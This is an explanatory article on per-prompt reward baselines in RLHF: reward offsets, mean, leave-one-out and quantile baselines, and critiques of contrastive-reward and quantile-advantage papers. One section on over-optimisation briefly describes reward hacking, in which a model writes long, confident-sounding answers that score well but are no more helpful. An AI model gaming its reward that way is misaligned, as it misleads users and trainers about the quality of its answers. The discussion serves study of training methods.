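# Per-Prompt Reward Baselines and Reference Quantiles in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

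## What is a per-prompt baseline, and why do raw reward scores need one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those judgements to score answers, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A per-prompt baseline is a number computed for one prompt, most simply the average score of several answers to it, which the training procedure subtracts from the score of every answer to that prompt. For example, if the average is 2.5, an answer that scores 3 gets 0.5 after the subtraction. Raw scores need a baseline because the zero point of a standard reward model can differ from one prompt to the next, and the usual training data doesn't determine it.

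### From human comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the standard pipeline into three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a pretrained model learns to imitate human-written answers to a set of prompts. The result is the starting policy, π0. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here, an action is a whole response y to a prompt x.

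Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so in the next stage annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The preferred response named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, while the rejected one answered "Jacob Zuma".

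Developers train the reward model, r(x,y), on many such choices. It is usually also a language model, with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into one number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model samples responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A KL penalty for moving away from π0 keeps the model from drifting into text that the reward model never saw in training. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026, though many developers turn it off when the reward comes from a program that checks the answer.

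### The offset that comparisons leave free

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_chosen) − r(x,y_rejected)) over the dataset.

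Only the difference between two scores enters this formula, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Take any function C(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define a new reward model r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x). Then

r′(x,y) − r′(x,y′) = r(x,y) + C(x) − r(x,y′) − C(x) = r(x,y) − r(x,y′).

Adding an offset C(x) that depends only on the prompt x to a reward model's scores doesn't change its predicted preferences, its training loss or its ranking of the responses to each prompt. C(x) could be 0 for a question about cooking and 40 for a question about tax, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt would not reveal the difference. So a score of 3 on one prompt is not comparable with a score of 3 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about whole domains. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, the data give no basis for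 comparing scores across the two domains.

The problem appears when reward models are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studies ensembles, in which several reward models score the same response and training uses, say, the minimum or median score. If each model has its own offset C(x), the minimum may just come from whichever model has the lowest offset on that prompt. The paper adds a term to the training loss, a small multiple of (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))², where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. This fixes the offset by pulling the two scores in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero. But zero then marks roughly the midpoint of whichever pair is in the dataset, which may be two good answers for one prompt and two poor ones for another.

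Per-prompt offsets account for a large part of the variation in real reward models' raw scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a public collection of responses with human ratings, the between-prompt share was 34% to 64% for six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the human ratings on the same prompts, it was about zero. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves offsets unconstrained, but this doesn't explain the whole gap, because three of the six models were trained on ratings, and that training does penalise a wrong offset.

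The offset can carry some information about which prompts have good answers in a pool of responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used the six models to pick the top 30% of responses from a pool that covered many prompts, this time in the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts. When they subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt, the chosen set got worse for every model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. This information is useful for filtering a dataset but much less useful in reinforcement learning, because the language model does not choose its prompts and can only redistribute probability among the possible responses to each one.

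### The objective and the update

The reinforcement-learning stage tries to find the policy π that maximises

E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} r(x,y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x)) ].

The outer average is over prompts, and the inner average is over responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that were unlikely under π0. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to π0.

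This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation in Lambert is short. For one prompt, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average over π of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum over all responses of π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Dividing by Z(x) turns π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) into a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise becomes the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

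π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The optimal policy reweights the starting policy according to reward. If one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e (about 2.7) when β = 1, and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so centring, which only subtracts a per-prompt number from the scores, doesn't change the optimum.

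Z(x) sums over every possible text, so no one can compute π* directly for a language model. Training approaches it in small steps. A policy gradient uses sampled responses to estimate how to change the model's parameters to increase expected reward. Each response contributes the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by its advantage. This raises the response's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. With a baseline b(x), the simplest form of the advantage is r(x,y) − b(x).

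### Two prompts with the same answers

A made-up example shows how the offset affects such a step. The model samples a group of eight responses to prompt A and another group of eight to prompt B, where a group is the set of responses sampled for one prompt. The scores on B are the scores on A plus 3, because C(x) is 3 higher for B.

| Response | A, raw | B, raw | A, centred on its mean | B, centred on its mean |
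|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 2.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The scores on A have a mean of 0.5, a median of 0.4 and a population standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.97. The scores on B have a mean of 3.5, a median of 3.4 and the same standard deviation, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the spread.

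Every response to B has a higher raw score than its counterpart on A, but the reward model predicts the same human choices for both prompts. For each prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers response 8 to response 7 is σ(0.7), or 67%.

If the policy gradient is multiplied by the raw score, it pushes up the probability of all eight answers to B, including the worst. That answer, at 2.0, gets a stronger push than the second-best answer to A, at 1.5. The surplus pushes would cancel out over a very large number of samples, but each training step uses only a handful of responses per prompt, so they add noise. Centring the scores removes the surplus immediately. Each prompt then has four responses with negative advantages and four with positive ones, and the advantages are the same size for both prompts.

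The number to subtract can also be a quantile, a cut-off with a given share of the scores below it. The median is the 50% quantile, or 50th percentile, and the 85th percentile has 85% of the scores below it. Eight scores can't be split exactly 85% to 15%, so software interpolates between neighbouring scores. The most common rule gives an 85th percentile of 1.47 for A and 4.47 for B. The mean, the median and the 85th percentile all rise by exactly 3 when the scores do, so subtracting any of them removes the offset equally well, and choosing between them requires some other reason.

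### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

The offset distorts comparisons between prompts. Reward models also make mistakes when comparing responses to the same prompt, and these mistakes lead to over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means a better response. It shows up as reward hacking, for instance when a model writes long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score is an imperfect measure of response quality.

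The standard historical source is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fitted the formula d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. As d grows, the logarithmic term eventually makes the gain shrink.

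A newer experiment of the same design suggests that the amount of preference data limits the achievable gain in true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. According to the paper, the gain grows roughly as the square root of the permitted KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, moving further from the starting policy brings no more true reward and risks losing some. Both experiments replace people with a larger reward model, so they measure how far a proxy departs from a known target, and proxies could depart further from real human judgement.

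Centring alone does not fix this. Suppose response 8 to prompt A scores 2.2 because the reward model scores padding as if it were thoroughness. After centring, the response has an advantage of 1.7, and training still reinforces it most.

### A baseline or the centre of a curve

A number computed for each prompt can enter training in two places, which the literature does not always distinguish. One is the gradient estimate, where the number is used as a baseline, b(x), to make each step less noisy. The baseline usually comes from the group of responses that the current policy has just sampled. For prompt A, it might be the group's mean reward, 0.5.

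A per-prompt baseline can serve as a reference reward, r_ref(x), the score that counts as good enough for the prompt. A curve applied to the reward then makes points gained below the reference count almost fully and points gained far above it count for little. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) uses the curve log σ(r(x,y) − r_ref(x)). For helpfulness, it sets the reference at an estimated 85th percentile of rewards for responses from the starting policy, which would be about 1.47 for prompt A. The curve changes the reward itself, and therefore the policy that training aims for.

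The unknown offset can also do more harm when a curve is applied to the raw scores. Suppose the curve flattens at a raw score of 2 for every prompt. Seven of the eight responses to A score below 2, so improving them would still increase the reward. All eight responses to B score 2 or higher, so training would treat even the worst one as already good enough.

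## Does subtracting an average change what the model learns?

Subtracting a per-prompt average doesn't change the optimal policy or the average direction of the policy gradient, but it does change how much the gradient estimate varies between sets of samples. Training takes a limited number of noisy steps, so this change can still affect the final model.

### Two proofs

The best policy under a KL penalty is π0(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Subtracting a baseline b(x) from every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(−b(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the best policy doesn't change. For prompt B, with a baseline of 3.5 and β = 0.5, both are divided by about 1,100, so every probability stays the same.

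The other proof concerns the update. The policy gradient is the average of r(x,y)·∇log π(y|x) over responses from the policy, where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. A baseline subtracts b(x)·∇log π(y|x) from each term, and the average of that quantity is

E[b(x)·∇log π(y|x)] = b(x)·Σ_y π(y|x)·∇π(y|x)/π(y|x) = b(x)·∇Σ_y π(y|x) = b(x)·∇1 = 0.

Probabilities always add up to 1, so an equal push on every response cancels out on average.

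The second proof works for any baseline that doesn't depend on the response whose gradient it multiplies. A batch mean that includes the response's own reward breaks this condition and biases the estimate, as Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. The training code must also treat the baseline as a constant, even when it comes from the current policy. If b(x) were the policy's expected reward and the code differentiated through it, the average of r(x,y) − b(x) would be zero for every policy, so there would be nothing to optimise.

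### What the baseline does change

Suppose the policy can give only responses 7 and 8 to prompt B, with raw scores of 4.5 and 5.2, and picks each half the time. One parameter controls the choice, and the derivative of the log-probability with respect to it is 0.5 for response 8 and −0.5 for response 7. With raw scores, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of 2.60 for response 8 and −2.25 for response 7. The average, 0.175, is correct, but each estimate is more than twelve times that size, and half of them have the wrong sign. Subtracting the mean score, 4.85, makes every estimate correct, since response 8 then gives 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 and response 7 gives −0.35 × −0.5 = 0.175.

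Real policies have far more than two responses, and no baseline removes all the noise. If the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its score, the noise depends roughly on the average squared multiplier. For the eight responses in the earlier example, this average is 1.18 on prompt A and 13.18 on prompt B with raw scores, and 0.93 on both after centring.

Takashiro and colleagues measured the effect in language-model training. They trained models to maximize the expected best reward among K responses, starting from an existing method that credits each response with its expected improvement over the best of K − 1 others. That credit is never negative, so training never pushes down the probability of a sampled response. They subtracted a baseline that keeps the credits unbiased and makes them sum to zero within each group. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gradient variance fell by 77.4% on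 average, and the rate of solving maths problems within 256 attempts rose by 2.4%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that rate rose by 5.2%. The experiment shows that a baseline reduces noise at this scale, but because a program checked the answers, it doesn't show how much that helps with a learned reward model.

Subtracting an average does more than lower variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that gradient noise and the curvature of the objective don't fully determine how learning proceeds in reinforcement-learning problems. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities. In that setting, the variance is unbounded with or without a baseline, but subtracting the policy's expected reward makes the updates less aggressive, which lets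 training converge to the best policy.

The two-response example suggests how this can happen. With raw scores, sampling response 7 early makes it more likely, so the learner samples it again and raises its probability further. A learner that takes large steps could settle on the worse answer, even though its gradient was correct on average at every step. Neither paper deals with language models, where the KL penalty and small steps should make this less likely.

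### The leave-one-out mean and the group mean

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought an older estimator, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), to language-model training. The policy samples G responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the mean reward of the other G − 1:

A_i = r_i − (1/(G−1))·Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

Each response's baseline excludes that response's own reward, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. With two responses per prompt (G = 2), the advantages are r_1 − r_2 and r_2 − r_1. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same signal before adding further safeguards.

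GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), now common in training models to reason, subtracts the mean of the whole group, r̄, including the response's own reward. The two are closely related. The mean of the others is (G·r̄ − r_i)/(G−1), so

r_i − (G·r̄ − r_i)/(G−1) = (G/(G−1))·(r_i − r̄).

For the eight scores on prompt A, the factor is 8/7:

| Response | Score | Mean of the other seven | Leave-one-out advantage | Group-mean advantage |
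|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.71 | −1.71 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.63 | −1.03 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.57 | −0.57 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.54 | −0.34 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.26 | 1.94 | 1.70 |

The top response gets 1.94 with the leave-one-out mean and 1.70 with the group mean. The bias in the group mean therefore makes the average gradient an eighth smaller but doesn't change its direction, much like a slightly lower learning rate. Lambert notes that the KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss in GRPO-style training and part of the reward in RLOO. A separate penalty doesn't shrink with the advantages, so the effective β is about 14% higher than the nominal one (a factor of 8/7). The original GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is a larger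 change.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then the standard algorithm for RLHF, using GPT-4 as the judge. Against reference summaries of Reddit posts, RLOO with four responses per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons and PPO won 67.6%. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on dialogue, the figures were 64.1% and 32.0%. The PPO dialogue run was probably poor, since its answers averaged 16.5 tokens against 60.6 for RLOO. A closer test of the per-prompt baseline compares RLOO with a version that uses a single baseline for all prompts, the running average of past rewards. That version won 70.7% on summaries and 55.3% in dialogue. RLOO also had the advantage of more responses per prompt, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the baseline.

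### What a learned value function offers

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the expected reward. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes what the critic adds. Before the first token, an accurate critic predicts the same quantity that the leave-one-out mean estimates. After that, its prediction changes as the response unfolds. If a solution takes a wrong turn, the expected reward falls at that point, and the critic can attribute the drop to the tokens responsible. By contrast, a group mean gives every token in the response the same advantage. A critic also works with one response per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest response in a group.

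Using a critic means running a second model, and a badly fitted critic can add noise. The gradient remains unbiased if the advantage uses the actual final reward, as it did in the main experiments with 4-billion-parameter models. An ordinary critic still did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, but it did better on a mixture of generated puzzles. A critic given information hidden from the policy, such as the solved grid, did best in all four settings tested.

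Venkatraman and colleagues also tried a mixture, Tether:

b = (1 − ρ)·(leave-one-out mean) + ρ·(critic's prediction).

Tether starts at ρ = 0 and gives the critic more weight as the critic's predictions improve. It beat the ordinary critic on all four sets of tasks but trailed the group mean on Sudoku. The experiments used two or three seeds per setting and didn't give the critic and the group mean equal compute, so the results are better evidence of when critics fail than of which baseline works best for a given amount of compute.

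### A baseline that rises and one that stays fixed

The leave-one-out mean, the group mean and the critic's estimate all change with the current policy. As training raises the scores, the baseline rises too, so a response needs to score above the model's current average to get a positive advantage. A developer can instead sample responses from the starting policy once, before reinforcement learning, and use their mean score as a fixed baseline.

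Suppose training raises all eight scores on prompt A by one point. The current mean becomes 1.5, and four responses still have positive advantages. With the fixed mean of 0.5 as the baseline, seven have positive advantages, and the average squared advantage rises from 0.93 to 1.93. A fixed baseline removes the reward model's arbitrary offset but keeps the average improvement since training began. Neither baseline changes the optimum, but the fixed one reduces noise less as the policy improves, unless a critic accounts for that improvement.

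### Contrastive rewards

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined a fixed baseline with PPO. For each training prompt, they sampled k responses from the SFT model, scored them, and subtracted the mean score from every reward PPO received for that prompt. They report that this helps PPO when the reward model is unreliable, and offer a theorem to explain why.

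The theorem assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that a single SFT response stands in for the average. Let r* be the true reward, c₀ the chance that the reward model gives 1 to a bad response, and c₁ the chance that it gives 0 to a good one. If the rewards of the new response and the SFT response are independent given r*, the theorem states that

E[r − r_base] = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_base) · (2P(r* = 1) − 1).

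Shen and colleagues interpret the first factor as a penalty on uncertainty because it shrinks as the error rates grow. They interpret the last factor as reducing the weight of difficult prompts.

The stated assumption doesn't imply this result. If the reward model is perfect, the SFT model always fails on a prompt, and the new policy succeeds half the time, the average contrastive reward is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, but the formula gives 1 × 0.5 × 0 = 0. The proof also requires the two rewards to agree equally often on good and bad responses (c₀ = c₁), because one step substitutes one error rate for the other.

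Even a corrected formula would describe the average contrastive reward on a prompt, and a per-prompt average doesn't affect the expected gradient. The difference in reward between good and bad responses guides training. The reward model gives good responses an average of 1 − c₁ and bad ones an average of c₀, so the gap is 1 − c₀ − c₁, and errors weaken the signal by that factor with or without a baseline.

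The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. The main ones used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to about 100 prompts each for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, judging each pair in both orders. When its judgments conflicted or it called a tie, three people voted. The table shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for contrastive rewards against PPO.

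| Task | Human-assisted | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (Anthropic) | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 21.7 / 67.6 / 10.7 |
| Helpfulness (Anthropic) | 58.0 / 7.0 / 35.0 | 20.6 / 68.6 / 10.8 |
| Summaries (OpenAI) | 59.0 / 13.0 / 31.0 | 39.0 / 49.0 / 12.0 |
| Safety (PKU) | 36.7 / 32.7 / 30.6 | 24.7 / 58.3 / 17.6 |

Contrastive rewards came out ahead in every row, but some of the numbers are doubtful. The human-assisted figures for helpfulness are probably a copying error, because the same three percentages appear in the paper's comparison with another method on summaries, and an ablation gives 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 for what should be the same test. The human-assisted percentages for summaries add up to 103. On harmlessness, GPT-4 alone found about 22 wins and 11 losses, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in twelve.

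The size of the gain also differed between two outside reward models. On 500 prompts from the PKU safety data, one scored contrastive rewards higher on 51.8%, no better than chance, and the other did so on 76.3%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model, contrastive rewards roughly matched PPO on a general chat benchmark (6.90 versus 6.88) but reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 11.6% to 4.3%.

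Shen and colleagues also split the prompts by the average score of the SFT model's responses. Contrastive rewards tended to raise reward more on the low-scoring prompts, which they call challenging. But a low average may just reflect a low offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that raw scores can differ widely between prompts even when human ratings barely differ.

### Where could the gain come from?

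The algebra suggests lower variance as the explanation, but PPO already subtracts a critic's prediction to reduce variance. With a perfect critic, subtracting b(x) from the rewards would lower the predictions by b(x) and leave every advantage unchanged, so it can reduce noise further only where the critic is wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also doubt that noise is the main obstacle in RLHF, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. When they varied a PPO setting that trades variance against bias, the reward was highest with the most variance and the least bias.

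Subtracting the average may make the critic's task easier, because the critic then has to learn only the improvement over the SFT model. Wu and colleagues prove that PPO isn't invariant to a per-prompt shift C(x) when the critic starts from the same parameters. If C(x) is added to the rewards, the critic must learn to add it to its predictions before the advantages match again. Until it does, the same batch of responses produces different updates. In the contrastive-reward experiments, though, the critic started as a copy of the reward model and may already have encoded some of the offsets, so subtracting them could have made its first predictions worse.

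Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Shen and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, so they compared two partly optimized policies. A method that learns faster or more steadily can be ahead then, even if both methods would eventually reach the same policy.

These explanations don't involve a change in the optimum, but the experiments also included two changes of scale, which can move it. The usual PPO code divides rewards by a running standard deviation. Shen and colleagues found that this number kept growing, which shrank the rewards and slowed learning, so they removed the division. They don't say whether the PPO run they compared against kept it. Dividing rewards by s without changing the KL penalty has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by s. If the PPO run kept the division, it was training towards a policy closer to the starting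 one.

They then multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor λ, the running mean of the raw reward divided by the running mean of the contrastive reward. This makes the target exp(λ·(r(x,y) − b(x))/β), so the effective KL coefficient is β/λ. If prompts A and B are equally common, had mean scores of 0.5 and 3.5 before training, and have each gained one point since, the mean raw reward is 3, the mean contrastive reward is 1, and λ is 3. Their KL coefficient of 0.05 would then act like one of 0.017. Early in training, λ can be very large because the policy has barely improved and the mean contrastive reward is close to zero.

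The factor λ also reintroduces the offset that the subtraction removed. If C(x) for prompt B were 13 instead of 3, the mean raw reward and λ would both be 8, even though the reward model would predict the same preferences. A control run with the same scaling but no subtraction would separate the effects of the two, but the paper's ablations don't include one. A change in the effective KL penalty therefore explains the reported gains at least as well as the subtraction does.

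## What does a median or quantile baseline do to the update?

Replacing the group mean with a median or another quantile changes which sampled responses the update makes more likely and which less likely. If the baseline is a fixed number for each prompt, the replacement doesn't change the average policy gradient, because the baseline's contribution averages to zero. A quantile baseline can therefore affect training only through departures from this ideal case, such as small groups, clipping and the reuse of old samples.

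Most of the evidence comes from verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and typically gives correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The cancellation also holds for learned reward models, but the experimental results are harder to transfer to them, because many of the effects depend on tied rewards and a learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score.

### A quantile of zeros and ones

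*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a baseline from each reward, as GRPO does, but uses the group's K-quantile instead of its mean. For K between 0 and 1, this is the smallest reward x for which at least a fraction K of the group's rewards are no higher than x.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the K-quantile baseline is also 0 or 1. If a share p of the group is correct, a share 1 − p of the rewards are 0. The baseline is therefore 0 when 1 − p ≥ K, or equivalently p ≤ 1 − K, and 1 otherwise.

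For K = 0.4, the threshold is a success rate of 0.6. In a group of eight, the baseline is 0 if up to four answers are correct and 1 if five or more are. The table shows two such groups. As in GRPO, the method divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.33 in both groups.

| Correct answers | Baseline | Value | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | Mean | 0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
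| 1 of 8 | 0.4-quantile | 0 | 3.02 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | Mean | 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.4-quantile | 1 | 0 | −3.02 |

The quantile method reinforces the one success on the hard prompt, penalises the one failure on the easy prompt, and ignores the other responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same two cases and calls the baseline "always sign-biased", but puts the threshold at p ≤ K. That threshold is correct only for the median, where K and 1 − K are equal. If half the rewards are 1, for example, the 85th percentile is 1, not 0.

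Wu and colleagues found that about 80% of responses had zero advantage during training, which they take as a sign that training with a mean baseline involves a lot of redundancy. But in this method the share of zeros is 1 − p on a hard prompt and p on an easy one, so the figure mainly shows that most groups were lopsided. It doesn't show that the ignored responses were useless, since using them could have made the gradient estimate less noisy.

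### The entropy argument and the results

The method is meant to control entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs. If entropy falls too early, the model keeps producing the same kind of solution. If it rises too far, the outputs become erratic and learning stalls. Wu and colleagues observed excessive entropy with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in probability than decreases. Entropy rose sharply in the first 80 steps or so, and accuracy later levelled off. Most of the rise came from responses with negative advantages.

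They attribute this to the mean's sensitivity to outliers, since a few high rewards can raise the mean above the scores of competent responses. But when rewards are only 0 or 1, the mean lies between 0 and 1, so a correct answer never gets a negative advantage, nor a wrong answer a positive one.

Their formal argument is separate from this explanation. It approximates the change in entropy after one small step of size η as

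ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(y|x), π(y|x)·(r(x,y) − b(x))),

where the covariance is over responses from the policy. The baseline contributes +η·b(x)·Cov(log π, π), and this covariance is positive unless all responses are equally likely. A higher baseline therefore means more entropy. Under this formula, a baseline of 0 on hard prompts limits the rise in entropy as far as any baseline between 0 and 1 can, and a baseline of 1 on easy prompts does the most to prevent a collapse.

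The main experiments trained Qwen3 base models and tested them on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and on the easier AMC 2023. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that were correct, with the mean baseline and with the 0.4-quantile baseline. Clip-Higher is DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates from the tokens that reduce entropy most, and GSPO is another variant of GRPO.

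| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Clip-Higher | 32.7 → 34.9 | 39.7 → 48.2 | 92.1 → 93.0 |
| 8B, Clip-Cov | 33.0 → 37.4 | 42.4 → 46.0 | 87.4 → 90.2 |
| 8B, KL-Cov | 33.3 → 33.4 | 44.9 → 44.7 | 86.0 → 88.0 |
| 30B, GSPO | 31.2 → 32.5 | 43.8 → 47.5 | 90.0 → 89.4 |

The quantile baseline does better in ten of the twelve comparisons, though the gains vary widely. The largest gain, 8.5 points on AIME 2024, came with almost no change in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts (71.2% to 71.6%), so the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Each year's AIME test set has only 30 problems, and the results don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so gains of a point or two could easily be noise.

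The choice of K also mattered in the 8-billion-parameter model. At K = 0.8, entropy and response length grew and accuracy levelled off early. At K = 0.2, training was stable but the model improved little. The suggested rule is to start with 0.4 if entropy is too high under the ordinary method and with 0.6 if it's too low.

### Successes and failures give the same average gradient

Let p now be the policy's true probability of answering a prompt correctly. Write g₊ for the average of ∇log π over its correct answers and g₋ for the average over its wrong ones. Because an equal push on every response cancels out on average, as the general proof for baselines showed,

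p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋ = 0.

With a fixed baseline b, a correct answer has advantage 1 − b and a wrong one has −b. The expected gradient is therefore

p·(1 − b)·g₊ − (1 − p)·b·g₋ = p·(1 − b)·g₊ + p·b·g₊ = p·g₊.

The baseline cancels out, so learning only from successes (b = 0), learning only from failures (b = 1) and using the mean as the baseline all give the same gradient on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches an equivalent result in a model with just a good and a bad answer, where the expected update depends only on the gap between their average advantages. In the first table, that gap is 3.02 with either baseline.

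The two methods' weights also can't be compared directly, because they multiply different terms. Wu and colleagues write GRPO's objective as √(p(1−p)) times a contrast between correct and wrong answers. On hard prompts, they write their own as √(p/(1−p)) times a term for correct answers alone. They conclude that their method shifts attention from moderately difficult prompts to rare successes. At p = 1/8, the weight is 0.33 for GRPO and 0.38 for their method. But g₋ is −g₊/7 here, so GRPO's contrast g₊ − g₋ equals 8/7 of g₊, and 0.33 × 8/7 is 0.38. For a fixed baseline and standard deviation, the two methods therefore give this prompt exactly the same expected gradient.

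The gains probably don't come from lower noise. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies the expected reward as the baseline that minimises variance. This is true under the earlier simplification that noise depends on the average squared advantage, because the mean minimises that average. At p = 1/8, the average before division by the standard deviation is 0.109 with the mean and 0.125 with the quantile. At p = 1/2, it is 0.25 with the mean and 0.5 with the quantile.

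### Where a difference can still come from

The actual quantile isn't fixed, because it is computed from a group that includes the response itself. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) covers this case when rewards are 0 or 1. It shows that if each advantage depends only on the response's own reward and the number of correct answers among the others, the expected gradient is κ(p) times the gradient of the success probability p. A group-based baseline can therefore change the size of a prompt's contribution to the expected update, but not its direction.

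For groups of eight and K = 0.4, and without the division by the standard deviation, this factor is easy to work out. Suppose exactly four of the other seven answers are correct. If the remaining answer is also correct, the group has five successes, the baseline is 1 and the advantage is 0. If it's wrong, the group has four successes, the baseline is 0 and the advantage is again 0. In every other case, being correct rather than wrong raises the advantage by exactly 1. The factor is therefore one minus the probability of that single case:

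κ(p) = 1 − 35·p⁴·(1 − p)³.

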